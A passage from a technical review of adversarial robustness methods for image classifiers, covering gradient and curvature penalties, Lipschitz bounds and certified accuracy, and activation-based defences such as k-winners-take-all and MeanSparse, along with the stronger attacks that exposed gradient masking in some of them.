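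The remaining gap of 4.5 points may come from how the two robust networks behave away from the clean images. At the clean images, they had the same average gradient norm and nearly the same curvature, but along the direction of an attack, the gradient and curvature grew faster in the network with the gradient penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that this network may have overfitted to the clean examples, which would be a modest failure of premise 2. They also trained the adversarially trained network for one more pass through the data, with the penalty applied at adversarial images. It reached 56.49%, slightly above adversarial training alone.

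Another of their experiments suggests that robustness depends on more than the size of the gradient. They trained a network so that its class gradients lined up with the edges in each image, without penalising the size of the gradients. Its accuracy was 35.02% under AutoAttack and 76.80% on clean images.

Curvature penalties still require a lot of computation on current networks. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, report that explicit penalties of this kind take about four times as much computation as ordinary training, although they aimed to stabilise explanations of a network's decisions rather than the decisions themselves.

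Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, penalise sensitivity without differentiating with respect to the input. For a given image, they rewrite each ReLU layer as the identity minus a correction along one direction, which they get from the layer's pre-activations. They carry these directions back through the weight matrices to get one input direction per hidden layer, and during training they penalise the network's response along these input directions.

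The directions seem to matter, since removing them from adversarial perturbations of MNIST digits cut the attack's success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.4%. The penalty took as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps and matched adversarial training with 40 steps, but only up to an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.012 times the size of the image. For comparison, DeepFool needed an average distortion of 0.207 by the same measure to fool Jakubovitz and Giryes's undefended MNIST network.

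## Bounding how much each layer can amplify a change

The penalties described so far reduce sensitivity at the training images, with no guarantee for other inputs. Limiting the weights constrains sensitivity at every input, because a trained network applies the same weights to all of them. If no layer can enlarge the difference between two inputs by more than a known factor, the whole network has a known limit too, even for images unlike its training data.

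### Multiplying the layers' norms

For a weight matrix $W$, this factor is the spectral norm,

$$\lVert W\rVert_2=\max_{v\neq 0}\frac{\lVert Wv\rVert_2}{\lVert v\rVert_2}$$

which equals the matrix's largest singular value. The matrix diag(3, 0.5), for example, has a spectral norm of 3, because it triples a change in its first input and stretches changes in every other direction by less. The limit holds for large changes as well as tiny ones, since a weighted sum has no curvature. A ReLU cannot push two numbers further apart either. A ReLU layer therefore enlarges differences by at most $\lVert W\rVert_2$, and for three layers

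$$\lVert h^{(3)}(x')-h^{(3)}(x)\rVert_2\;\le\;\lVert W_3\rVert_2\,\lVert W_2\rVert_2\,\lVert W_1\rVert_2\,\lVert x'-x\rVert_2$$

The product of the norms is thus an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

Szegedy and colleagues calculated such bounds for AlexNet and got 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. Their product is about 790,000, excluding the normalisation layers, which have their own bounds. Szegedy and colleagues warned that a large bound doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist.

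The warning was sensible because the bounds can be extremely loose. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compares bounds on the convolutional part of two networks with the largest amplification found by sampling. For AlexNet, the bound was 2,510 and the largest sampled amplification was 0.0073. For the deeper GoogLeNet, the figures were about ten trillion and 0.048. The true maximum for each network lies between its two figures, since sampling can miss the worst pair of inputs.

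A product of norms is exact only if each layer passes on its change in the direction that the next layer stretches most, and only if the ReLUs in between are active. The earlier pair diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10) has norms whose product is 100, but together the matrices leave every distance unchanged. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that computing the exact constant is NP-hard. It is more practical to train networks for which the product is both small and nearly exact. Orthogonal weight matrices are suitable because all their singular values are 1, so they preserve the length of every vector and have no direction of greatest stretch.

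### Parseval networks

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, trained networks whose weight matrices stay close to orthogonal. They wanted the rows of each hidden layer's matrix to be perpendicular to one another and to have length 1, which in symbols is $WW^\top = I$. Restoring this exactly after every training step would take too much computation, so they followed each ordinary step with one small correction:

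$$W \leftarrow (1+\beta)W-\beta\,WW^\top W$$

This is a single step of gradient descent on a penalty for departing from orthogonality. It turns each singular value $s$ into $s+\beta s(1-s^2)$, moving it towards 1. With $\beta=0.0003$, the value Cisse and colleagues used for CIFAR, a singular value of 2 becomes 1.9982. The correction is tiny, but training repeats it tens of thousands of times, and the singular values ended up tightly clustered around 1. For wide fully connected layers, they saved time by correcting only a random 30% of the rows at each step.

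Residual networks need a further modification because their layers add a correction to their own input, giving $x+g(x)$. Even if $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, this sum can double the difference between two inputs. Cisse and colleagues instead used a weighted average, $\alpha x+(1-\alpha)g(x)$, which cannot enlarge the difference. They applied only ordinary weight decay to the final layer, so the network as a whole had no fixed limit on amplification and no robustness guarantee.

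They measured the strength of an attack in decibels, where a lower number means a stronger attack. At 50 dB the perturbation's norm is 0.3% of the image's, at 40 dB 1%, and at 33 dB 2.2%. The table gives accuracy in per cent for wide residual networks. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset and training | Clean | 50 dB | 40 dB | 33 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.63 | 90.16 | 76.62 | 67.21 |
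| CIFAR-10, Parseval | 96.28 | 93.03 | 81.76 | 69.10 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 95.49 | 91.17 | 86.75 | 84.87 |
| CIFAR-10, Parseval and adversarial | 96.08 | 92.51 | 86.89 | 84.53 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 79.70 | 65.76 | 44.62 | 34.49 |
| CIFAR-100, Parseval | 80.72 | 72.43 | 55.41 | 41.19 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 79.23 | 67.06 | 56.71 | 51.78 |
| CIFAR-100, Parseval and adversarial | 80.19 | 73.41 | 58.86 | 39.56 |
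| SVHN, ordinary | 98.38 | 97.04 | 92.71 | 88.11 |
| SVHN, Parseval | 98.13 | 97.86 | 93.55 | 88.47 |

Parseval training raised clean accuracy on both CIFAR datasets, which is unusual for a defence. Its largest gain was 11 points, on CIFAR-100 at 40 dB. On CIFAR-10 at 33 dB it added only 2 points, while adversarial training added nearly 18. *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (2019) calls the improvement negligible, on the grounds that accuracy fell at much the same rate as in an ordinary network. That is fair for CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell 27 points from clean images to 33 dB, compared with 28 for the ordinary network. It is a little harsh for CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell 40 points compared with 45.

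The attacks were weak by later standards. Cisse and colleagues attacked their networks only with FGSM, and their adversarial training also used one-step examples. If an image's typical pixel brightness is half the maximum, 33 dB corresponds to changing each pixel by about 3/255, well below the usual 8/255. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' comparison with PGD showed that FGSM can also greatly overstate robustness. In addition, FGSM limits the $\ell_\infty$ size of a perturbation, while the orthogonality constraint limits $\ell_2$ distances. A perturbation of 8/255 in every colour value of a CIFAR image has an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, so even a strict limit of 1 on every layer's amplification would allow large changes in the scores.

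### Layers that cannot stretch a difference

If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, then so is the network, and no hidden layer's responses can move further than the input did. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) groups the methods for making such layers by whether they impose the constraint through a penalty (as in Parseval networks), the formula that produces the weights, or the optimiser.

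Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value. This turns diag(3, 0.5) into diag(1, 0.17), which is 1-Lipschitz but shrinks the second input to a sixth of its size. Several such layers may nearly erase a distinction that the classifier needs.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, therefore pushed all the singular values to 1. They used Björck and Bowie's 1971 algorithm, which in its simplest form repeats the Parseval correction with $\beta=1/2$. Over four rounds, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. They ran two or three rounds inside every forward pass, so that the weights were trained with the correction applied, and 15 or more at the end to enforce the constraint more closely.

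Another formula starts with any square matrix $\theta$ and uses the matrix exponential $\exp(\theta-\theta^\top)$ as the weight matrix, which is always orthogonal. In two dimensions, $\theta-\theta^\top$ contains a single free number $t$, and its exponential is a rotation by the angle $t$. Training can therefore set $t$ to any value without making the layer stretch the difference between two inputs.

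Attention, the operation at the core of transformers, doesn't fit this scheme. It multiplies parts of its input by one another, so its sensitivity grows without limit as the input grows. Modified versions exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Why sorting works better than ReLUs

Orthogonal weights alone do not preserve the gradient's length, because a ReLU with a negative input passes back no gradient. For example, if two units have pre-activations of 3 and −1, and the gradient from later layers is (0.6, 0.8), the ReLUs pass back (0.6, 0), and the gradient's length falls from 1 to 0.6. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot compensate with larger weights, as an ordinary network can.

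Anil and colleagues proved that this restriction can force a network to be linear. Suppose a network has one output, weight matrices with spectral norms of at most 1, and activation functions that act on each unit separately, never decrease and have slopes of at most 1. If its input gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network computes a linear function. Such a network therefore cannot represent the absolute value $|x|$, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0. The usual construction, $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$, has two layers with spectral norms of $\sqrt2$ each, so the product of the norms is 2, although the function never enlarges a difference. In practice, their ReLU networks kept most units switched on, which preserved the gradient but made the networks behave more like linear functions.

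Their alternative, GroupSort, divides a layer's pre-activations into groups and sorts each group by size. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so the gradient keeps its length on the way back. With groups of two, called MaxMin, a 1-Lipschitz network can compute the absolute value exactly:

1. The first layer turns $x$ into $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$.
2. MaxMin puts the larger number first, giving $(|x|,-|x|)/\sqrt2$.
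3. The last layer subtracts the second number from the first and divides by $\sqrt2$, which leaves $|x|$.

Both weight matrices have a norm of exactly 1. Anil and colleagues also proved that GroupSort networks with suitable limits on their weights can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function. Brau and colleagues caution that this proof uses $\ell_\infty$ limits on the weights and does not carry over directly to the $\ell_2$ setting.

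The case against ReLUs depends on the network's architecture. A residual layer can compute $x+2\max(0,-x)$, which equals $|x|$ for every $x$. Bounding the two parts separately would give a limit of 3, but the layer as a whole is 1-Lipschitz because the parts have opposite slopes when $x$ is negative and partly cancel. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) shows that residual networks of this kind, with only ReLU activations, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output.

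### From a margin to a guarantee

A known Lipschitz constant makes it possible to prove that an answer will not change. Let $y$ be the class with the highest score and $j$ any other class, and let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the scores. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the list of scores by some $\Delta$ with $\lVert\Delta\rVert_2\le L\lVert\delta\rVert_2$. For a given length of $\Delta$, the gap between $y$ and $j$ closes fastest when one score falls and the other rises by the same amount, $\lVert\Delta\rVert_2/\sqrt2$ each. The gap therefore shrinks by at most $\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$:

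$$z_y(x+\delta)-z_j(x+\delta)\;\ge\;z_y(x)-z_j(x)-\sqrt2\,L\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

Call the gap between the two highest scores the margin $m$. The right-hand side stays positive for every rival class, and the answer stays the same, as long as

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2<\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

With $L=1$, a margin of 0.5 certifies a radius of 0.354. The usual radius for CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or 0.141, which needs a margin of 0.2. Covering every perturbation within the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 would need a margin of 2.46. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a version of the rule for other norms.

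Computing the certificate requires one forward pass and no search for attacks, so masked gradients cannot inflate it. It also applies to a new image without assuming that low sensitivity at the training images carries over. It guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct, so certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a large enough margin. Robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy, its lower bound, and accuracy under attack, its upper bound.

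A large margin does not show that a network is robust unless $L$ is also small. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary residual network had a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but a perturbation of length 0.07 eliminated it. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image, with a margin of only 0.34. With $L$ fixed, a larger certified radius requires training for a larger margin. One common loss subtracts a fixed amount from the correct class's score before computing cross-entropy, so that the class has to outscore the others by more than that amount.

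The proof assumes exact arithmetic, which computers do not use. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that rounding in the network itself produces counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified certifier. Someone who controls the weights can exploit this to get false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. The certified radius can also be too large because the usual method for finding a spectral norm approaches it from below, so stopping early makes $L$ too small.

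### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The highest figures come from Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), who scaled 1-Lipschitz networks to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. Their optimiser multiplies each orthogonal matrix by a small rotation at every step, so the matrix stays orthogonal apart from small numerical errors, which they remove once per pass through the data. To mix neighbouring parts of the image, the network shifts some responses by one position instead of using convolutions, and these shifts don't change any lengths. Its activation function takes the absolute value of some units and leaves the rest unchanged.

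The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracies, in per cent, that Hu and colleagues report. AOL is a 2022 design with nearly orthogonal layers, and BRONet is a 2025 network with exactly orthogonal ones. The extra data are images generated by a diffusion model.

| Network | Extra data | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
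| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |

These are strong results for a guarantee, but the radii are small. A perturbation of length 36/255 spread evenly over a CIFAR image changes each colour value by less than one brightness level, and even 108/255 is below the standard $\ell_2$ attack budget of 0.5.

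Training with generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 percentage points at the smaller radius and 12 at the larger one, about as much as the field had gained from several years of better layer designs. It also nearly eliminated the differences between designs. Across seven older types of layer trained with such images, certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%.

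On ImageNet at a radius of 36/255, the largest LipNeXt reached 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy without generated images. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, reached 49.3% and 37.6% without generated images and 52.3% and 40.7% with them, so LipNeXt's lead in certified accuracy over the best earlier result is only half a point. The lead is larger at a radius of 1, where a LipNeXt trained for that radius reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for an earlier network, LiResNet.

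### The dispute over lost accuracy

Ordinary ImageNet classifiers do far better than 57% on clean images. One explanation is that 1-Lipschitz networks cannot express good enough classifiers. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) penalised the product of the layers' norms in small ReLU networks trained on MNIST. Heavier penalties reduced clean accuracy and eventually stopped improving the certificates. The certificates were about as poor on training images as on new ones, which suggested that the networks were underfitting. The paper also proved that limiting the product restricts how often and how sharply a ReLU network's slope can change. Its simplest example was the absolute value function.

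They objected to this way of enforcing the limit, not to Lipschitz classifiers in general. They calculated that 95% of CIFAR-10 images lie at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class, so there is a Lipschitz function that would certify those images to a radius of 2.29, sixteen times the usual radius. But that function memorises the images, and they expected it to generalise poorly.

Béthune and colleagues argue that the limit does not reduce accuracy. Their main argument is that every ordinary network has some Lipschitz constant $L$, and dividing its scores by $L$ gives a 1-Lipschitz function that makes the same decisions. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which it could only memorise.

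The poor reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks has been attributed to the loss function. Suppose that two images from opposite classes are 0.2 apart. A 1-Lipschitz network with one output can give them at best +0.1 and −0.1, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.525 for the correct class. The cross-entropy loss is then 0.64, compared with 0.69 for guessing, so separating the pair barely reduces the loss. Multiplying the output by 100 before computing the loss raises this probability to 0.99995. With a well-chosen multiplier, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

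The rescaling argument settles only the question of accuracy. Rescaling does not improve robustness, because dividing the scores by $L$ also divides the margins by $L$. Béthune and colleagues accept that beyond a certain point, larger certificates require giving up some accuracy on the training data. Researchers still dispute whether a network can have both high accuracy and useful margins.

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues had argued that for some tasks, it may be impossible for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. In their example, one feature usually matches the label and many others are each faintly related to it. An accurate classifier relies on the faint features, which an attacker can reverse with small changes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image datasets are unlike this example. In CIFAR-10, the closest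 training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in $\ell_\infty$, nearly seven times the 8/255 perturbation budget. They proved that when classes are at least two budgets apart, scoring an image by its distance to each class gives a classifier that is both accurate and robust. But computing those distances requires knowing every possible image in each class, so the proof shows that such a classifier exists without showing that anyone can learn it from 50,000 examples.

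Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, think the difficulty lies here. They constructed a task in which each input is a string of random +1s and −1s followed by one tiny number. The sign of the tiny number always gives the label. The string also determines the label, but through an arbitrary rule with no pattern to learn. A classifier that uses the tiny number is perfect until an attacker sets that number to zero. A robust classifier has to learn the rule case by case, and they made the strings long enough that the training data cover less than 2% of the cases. Any learning method therefore has an average accuracy below 51% under attack, although a perfectly robust classifier exists.

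CIFAR-10 seems to have something in common with this task. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which its images vary most, leaving only about 2% of the variation, and an ordinary network still classified 85% of test images correctly. Much of the useful information therefore lies in differences so small that a perturbation can overwrite them. Their 1-Lipschitz networks fit the training images with almost perfect certified accuracy, even at a radius of 1, but did much worse on new images. One architecture reached either 93.2% clean or 61.7% certified accuracy depending on the loss, which makes it hard to attribute the weaker results to the architecture. Doubling the training data raised certified accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

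The main problem may be underfitting on some datasets and lack of data on others. On CIFAR-10, enlarging LipNeXt without extra data eventually raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, as one would expect if lack of data were the main problem. On 400 ImageNet classes, with no generated images, quadrupling the network's width raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

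## Activation functions that block or clip responses

A designer can also change the activation function instead of the weights, so that hidden units block part of a perturbation. Bounded ReLUs cap every response, k-winners-take-all keeps only a layer's largest responses, and MeanSparse replaces values close to their average with the average. All three have flat regions, and the last two also have jumps, so gradient-based attacks may fail on them for much the same reason they failed on saturated sigmoids.

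### Capping each response

Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, were worried about perturbations that build up from layer to layer. They therefore replaced the ReLU, which has no upper limit, with the bounded ReLU,

$$f_t(a) = \min\big(\max(0,a),\,t\big)$$

which is flat below 0 and above the cap $t$. In their experiments $t$ was 1. A much higher cap would rarely come into play, and a much lower one would stop useful information from getting through.

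How much a cap helps depends on the unit's starting pre-activation. The table shows the effect of the 0.784 shift from the earlier 784-pixel example at different starting points.

| Pre-activation | Change in ReLU response | Change in response with a cap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 → 0.884 | +0.784 | +0.784 |
| 0.9 → 1.684 | +0.784 | +0.100 |
| 1.5 → 0.716 | −0.784 | −0.284 |
| 2.5 → 1.716 | −0.784 | 0 |

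The cap makes no difference to a unit that stays between 0 and 1, where the slope is still 1.

Zantedeschi and colleagues supported the cap with a bound on how far a perturbation $\Delta x$ can move the output. In a ReLU network, the output moves by at most $M\lVert\Delta x\rVert$, where $M$ is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. With ReLUs capped at $t$, it moves by at most $t\lVert\mathbf 1\rVert$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. They considered this an improvement because it does not depend on the weights. However, the bound is not useful for small perturbations, because it does not shrink with the perturbation. For a layer of 100 capped units with $t=1$, the limit is 10 whether the attacker changes one pixel by one brightness level or replaces the whole image.

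Capping hidden responses also does not meaningfully restrict what a network can compute. Pixel values have a limited range, so every hidden response in a ReLU network has some maximum. Dividing a layer's weights and biases by that maximum, and multiplying the next layer's weights by it, keeps every response at or below 1 without changing the network's output on any image, including adversarial ones. Every vulnerable ReLU network therefore has an equally vulnerable counterpart with capped units, so a cap can help only if training happens to find a different network.

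The first experiments gave mixed results. On MNIST, under FGSM with a budget of 0.1, the cap raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 73.88% to 87.74%, but it lowered a residual network's from 61.88% to 58.51%. Zantedeschi and colleagues used only the convolutional design after that. They also combined the cap with a second measure, adding ten noisy copies of each image to the training data, and this measure seems to have done most of the work. They enlarged FGSM perturbations until the network's answer changed, and recorded the size of the perturbation relative to the image:

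| MNIST network | Perturbation needed | Average size of the loss gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.202 | 0.0609 |
| Noise in training | 0.440 | 0.0244 |
| Noise in training and cap | 0.471 | 0.0753 |

Adding the cap to the noise raised the required perturbation by 7% but tripled the loss gradient, making it larger than in the undefended network. On CIFAR-10, noise alone did slightly better than noise with the cap against all five attacks that Zantedeschi and colleagues transferred from another network.

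They did not claim perfect security, but they argued that an attacker would need perturbations large enough to see. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tested this with their own attack, which searches for the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation that produces a chosen wrong answer. They could not get the source code, so they rebuilt the defence from its description. The attack needed no changes and succeeded on every image. The table gives the average $\ell_2$ distortion over 1,000 test images.

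| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Cap | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| Noise | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Noise and cap | 2.58 | 0.67 |

The cap alone raised the required distortion by 5% on MNIST and 4% on CIFAR-10. It made almost no difference when the training data already contained noise. The full defence raised the required distortion by only 26% on MNIST, though it had more than doubled it when measured with FGSM. FGSM often overshoots the nearest misclassified image, so a defence can look good just by making it overshoot further. Carlini and Wagner also found the altered images no easier to spot than those made against an undefended network.

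### Passing on only the largest responses

In a bounded ReLU, each unit's response depends only on its own pre-activation. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, made the units of a layer compete. Their activation function looks at all the pre-activations $a_1,\dots,a_N$ in a layer and keeps the $k$ largest:

$$\phi_k(a)_j = \begin{cases} a_j & \text{if } a_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

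Such competition was first proposed in the 1980s, for units whose outputs were either on or off. Xiao and colleagues set $k$ as a fixed share $\gamma$ of each layer's size, usually 0.1 or 0.2, and in convolutional layers they ranked the values of all filters at all positions together. Networks with a small $\gamma$ were slow to train, so the researchers started with a larger share and reduced it in small steps, with two passes through the data after each.

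This function makes hidden responses more sensitive to the input. For example, in a layer of four units with $k=2$, pre-activations of (3, 2.10, 2.00, −1) give responses of (3, 2.10, 0, 0). If the second pre-activation falls by 0.06 and the third rises by 0.06, the third becomes larger than the second, and the responses change to (3, 0, 2.06, 0). The change in the responses has length 2.94, about 35 times the length of the change in the pre-activations, which is 0.085.

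Xiao and colleagues wanted these jumps to make adversarial examples "evasive rather than eliminated", since they thought such examples may be unavoidable in an accurate network. Each set of winning units gives a different linear function of the input, and the output jumps when the set changes. They proved that, in a layer with random weights, a smaller change in the input is enough to alter the set of winners when the layer is wider. An attacker's gradient is then valid only in a tiny region around the current image.

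Training also uses gradients, but with respect to the weights, and Xiao and colleagues found that the loss changed fairly smoothly as the weights changed. They argue that different images activate largely separate sets of units in a wide layer, so a weight update changes the winning units for only a few images at a time, and the resulting jumps nearly disappear in the total loss.

The function was tested on ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, using CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of about 8/255. Robust accuracy here is the lowest accuracy measured across several attacks, including PGD.

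| Training and activation | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, k-winners-take-all ($\gamma=0.1$) | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial, ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% |
| Adversarial, k-winners-take-all ($\gamma=0.1$) | 78.9% | 50.7% |

The improvement also appeared with two other kinds of adversarial training and on photographs of house numbers, where robust accuracy after adversarial training rose from 42.7% to 56.9%. Reducing $\gamma$ well below 0.1 sharply lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

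Xiao and colleagues knew that Athalye and colleagues had broken other defences whose gradients were uninformative, but gave two reasons to expect a different outcome for their own. First, an attacker would need a smooth substitute for the activation function in every layer, and the errors of these substitutes would add up. Second, adversarial examples made on separate networks, even an independently trained copy, fooled their networks less often than direct gradient attacks did. If the gradients were masked, one would expect the examples from separate networks to succeed more often.

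### What remained after a better attack

Tramèr and colleagues chose k-winners-take-all as one of the thirteen defences they studied because its designers, Xiao and colleagues, had masked the gradient on purpose. They thought the failure of transferred attacks was weak evidence for the defence, since adversarial examples often transfer badly between networks, even ones with the same architecture. Xiao and colleagues had not tried any attack that queries the defended network directly without using its gradient. Their gradient attacks had taken only 20 to 40 steps, with no restarts. Some of the attacks also minimised $\ell_2$ distance, although the budget was in $\ell_\infty$. These should have been much less successful than attacks designed for the $\ell_\infty$ budget, but the two kinds often scored within a few points of each other.

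Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps on the released networks. The loss fluctuated strongly and did not reliably get worse for the network, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. Close to a clean image, the loss was roughly piecewise constant, with several abrupt jumps within a 0.1% change to the input.

A function with jumps can still have a clear overall trend. Rounding a number down to the nearest thousandth, for example, gives a staircase with a slope of zero on every step, but comparing two points 0.1 apart shows the trend, because their rounded values also differ by 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues used a similar idea when they averaged the gradient over many randomly altered copies of the image, which smooths out the jumps and leaves the trend. Their attack treated the network as a whole, so they did not need a smooth substitute for each layer.

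With a budget of 8/255, the attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. This is stronger evidence than the re-tests of the saturated and capped networks, because Tramèr and colleagues attacked the original networks rather than copies. They also contacted the designers of all thirteen defences beforehand, and everyone who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

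The second figure is more damaging because adversarial training with ordinary ReLUs had given 43.6% in the original tests, so k-winners-take-all removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training. The jumps made PGD fail during training as well as testing, so the network trained mostly on images that were not its worst cases. The networks that Qin and colleagues trained with only one or two PGD steps had failed in much the same way.

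### Replacing small deviations with the mean

MeanSparse, a method from 2024 that its developers revised in 2025, avoids this problem by leaving training alone. It starts with a network that has already been through adversarial training. For every channel (the set of values that one convolutional filter produces across an image), it uses the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$. An extra operator next to the activation function then changes each value $a$ in that channel as follows:

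$$m(a) = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 1 and $\alpha = 0.25$, the operator replaces every value from 1.75 to 2.25 with 2 and leaves all others unchanged. A perturbation that moves a value from 1.9 to 2.1 therefore does not change the operator's output.

The developers argue that small variations around the mean matter little for classification but give an attacker a lot of room. The first claim is easy to check when a channel's values are normally distributed. The last column of the table shows how much of a very small shift in all the values passes through on average, including the effect of the jumps at the edges of the band.

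| $\alpha$ | Values replaced by the mean | Share of the channel's variance removed | Average share of a small shift passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 0.03% | 99.97% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 3% | 97% |
| 1 | 68% | 20% | 80% |

At $\alpha=0.25$, the operator replaces a fifth of the values but removes less than half a per cent of the variance, so clean accuracy should hardly change. A larger $\alpha$ blocks more perturbations but also removes more of the information the classifier uses. If $\alpha$ is large enough, every value becomes the mean and the network produces the same output for every image.

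The last column casts doubt on the second half of the argument. If a perturbation raises all the values in the channel by 0.1 standard deviations, again with $\alpha=0.25$, about 16% of them stay inside the band and do not change. Another 76% stay outside it and rise by 0.1. The remaining 8% cross an edge of the band and jump by about 0.3, because a value that leaves the band undergoes at once all the change that the operator had suppressed. The average rise is 0.0996, almost the same as without the operator. A later unit that sums many such values would receive nearly the same total shift, and an attacker who chooses the sign of each change can still make the changes add up.

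Real channels may not be normally distributed, and an attack may move values inside and outside the band by different amounts. Still, the example shows how a network can resist gradient attacks without becoming less sensitive. The operator's slope is zero inside the band, and the gradient does not reflect the jumps at the band's edges, so an attacker who follows the gradient gets no information from a fifth of the values in the example.

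### Has MeanSparse made networks more robust?

The developers acknowledge that the operator masks gradients, and they found that adding it to an ordinarily trained network does not make the network robust. Their main evidence for a benefit is that adding it to leading adversarially trained networks raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10, from 42.67% to 44.78% on CIFAR-100 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet. Gains of around two points would be valuable at the top of a leaderboard, especially since they need no further training.

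AutoAttack is a weaker test here than for most networks on the leaderboard, because three of its four attacks use gradients. Gradient masking can make these attacks fail even in a network without jumps. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes classifiers with a fully differentiable front end that were surprisingly resistant to PGD and to AutoAttack's gradient attacks, including FAB, which was meant to handle masked gradients. Adversarially training the classifier behind the front end could increase this resistance further. If an adversarially trained network with a masking component scores well, some of its measured robustness could therefore be an artefact of masking, and AutoAttack alone would not show how much.

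A standard remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018. The attacker runs the defended network unchanged, but computes the gradient with a smooth approximation in place of the component that obstructs it. Brendel and Bethge had used the same principle against saturated sigmoids. For an operator that removes small deviations, an obvious approximation is the identity function, whose slope is 1 everywhere, very close to the average share in the table for small $\alpha$.

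The RobustBench leaderboards for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 list results from such attacks. The attacks were the two versions of PGD in AutoAttack, with BPDA added.

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Lowest known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100, original | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
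| CIFAR-100, with MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The gain disappears on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, attacking with the better gradients lowered accuracy by 2.18 points, or 218 of the 10,000 test images. Square Attack had also failed on those images, so a gradient-free attack can fail to reveal gradient masking on this scale.

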